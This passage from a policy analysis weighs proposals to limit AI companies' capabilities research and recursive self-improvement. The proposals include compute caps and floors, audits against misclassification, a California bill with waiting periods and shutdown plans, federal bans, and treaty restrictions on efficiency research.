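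Whether a rule works also depends heavily on what counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety research and outsiders keep access to the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than exempt work that advances capabilities. They treat activities that need little compute as negligible.

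That last choice is risky because small runs can produce algorithmic progress. The widely used Muon optimiser, for example, came from the NanoGPT speedrun, whose runs need only eight chips for a minute or two. The best defence of the choice is that a company must still test a small-scale discovery in larger runs before trusting it, especially if the method's benefits depend on scale, and the cap would cover those runs.

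Companies could also cheat. The longer version of the plan, by Dean and Larsen (2026), lists seven ways to do so, including doing research on someone else's chips and misclassifying capabilities work. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method couldn't withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company reporting 15% could actually be using 21%. They suggest disclosures every two weeks, each describing perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work. The disclosures would start as part of a company's SB 53 framework and later move to a channel with real liability, such as its financial reports.

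Lifland and colleagues had suggested a variant in August that sets floors instead of a cap. A company would have to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work whose code and outputs it publishes, leaving at most 5% for anything else. Auditors would check only that the company had published the work, not whether it was about safety. A company would have little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety work, because its competitors could read it. But the published work might still include some useful training methods, which small developers could read too.

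Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities, perhaps with the ECI and some private benchmarks, and adjust the floors accordingly. This is attractive when g is unknown because, if capabilities rise too fast, the regulator can raise the floors without knowing whether more compute or better algorithms caused the rise.

Their alternative to the floors is a waiting period, under which a company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. If AI is causing most of the current acceleration, as METR guesses, this rule could slow algorithmic progress considerably. It would not slow advances that human researchers make without AI.

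### California's bill

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that California's November recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January. On 7 December, the first day of the new session, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor.

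The bill resembles the AI Futures Project's proposals. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would cap the share of computing power a leading developer can devote to recursive self-improvement and make the developer wait before using a new model internally to train others. Developers would publish monthly reports on how much compute they use for safety and for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the wider package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

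The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, which is often enough to respond to a sudden acceleration and wouldn't require a new vote each time. Legislators removed this kind of power from an earlier draft of SB 53, and it is far from certain that they will now trust an agency with more power.

Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them, and that the cost of independent evaluation was still undetermined. A list of five companies is simple to administer and doesn't depend on g. But if g is 30, a sixth company may be able to match their capabilities within months, on a budget that none of these limits covers.

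Two federal proposals from September would prohibit more. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Senator Bernie Sanders's legislation would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

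### Restricting the research itself

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues combines a cap on training with restrictions on research that makes training more efficient. The higher g is, the sooner governments would need those restrictions. At g = 3, the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored could produce the example capability with a year's work after 4.8 years of progress. At g = 30, it could do so after about a year and a half of progress, and the hardware limits would fail before most of the monitoring was ready.

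The most obvious objection to restricting algorithmic research is that the restrictions would be hard to enforce, because a better algorithm leaves little to inspect. A government could interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and watch for unexplained gains in efficiency, and would still miss some of the work. Supporters can answer that the restrictions don't have to catch all of it. Large experiments need monitored chips, and if most future gains are scale-dependent, small secret experiments will find few methods that matter. That answer is much weaker if the gains come mainly from better data.

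The objection about research freedom is harder to answer. Methods that reduce the compute needed for training are ordinary computer science, and a paper describing one could also help a hospital train a model to read scans. A ban would affect universities and individuals who have never trained anything dangerous. The US Atomic Energy Act offers a precedent, since it treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it. But far more people train models in their ordinary work than design nuclear weapons. A cap on research compute is less intrusive, because it limits large experiments at a few companies and leaves people free to think, publish and work on small models.

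Plan A would instead make new methods public. That helps a secret project, but it also lets inspectors estimate how much compute the project needs. Under the draft treaty, a secret project would have to discover the methods itself, which should slow it down, but public evidence about g would disappear as researchers stopped publishing. Inspectors would then have to set hardware limits knowing even less about how fast the required compute was falling.
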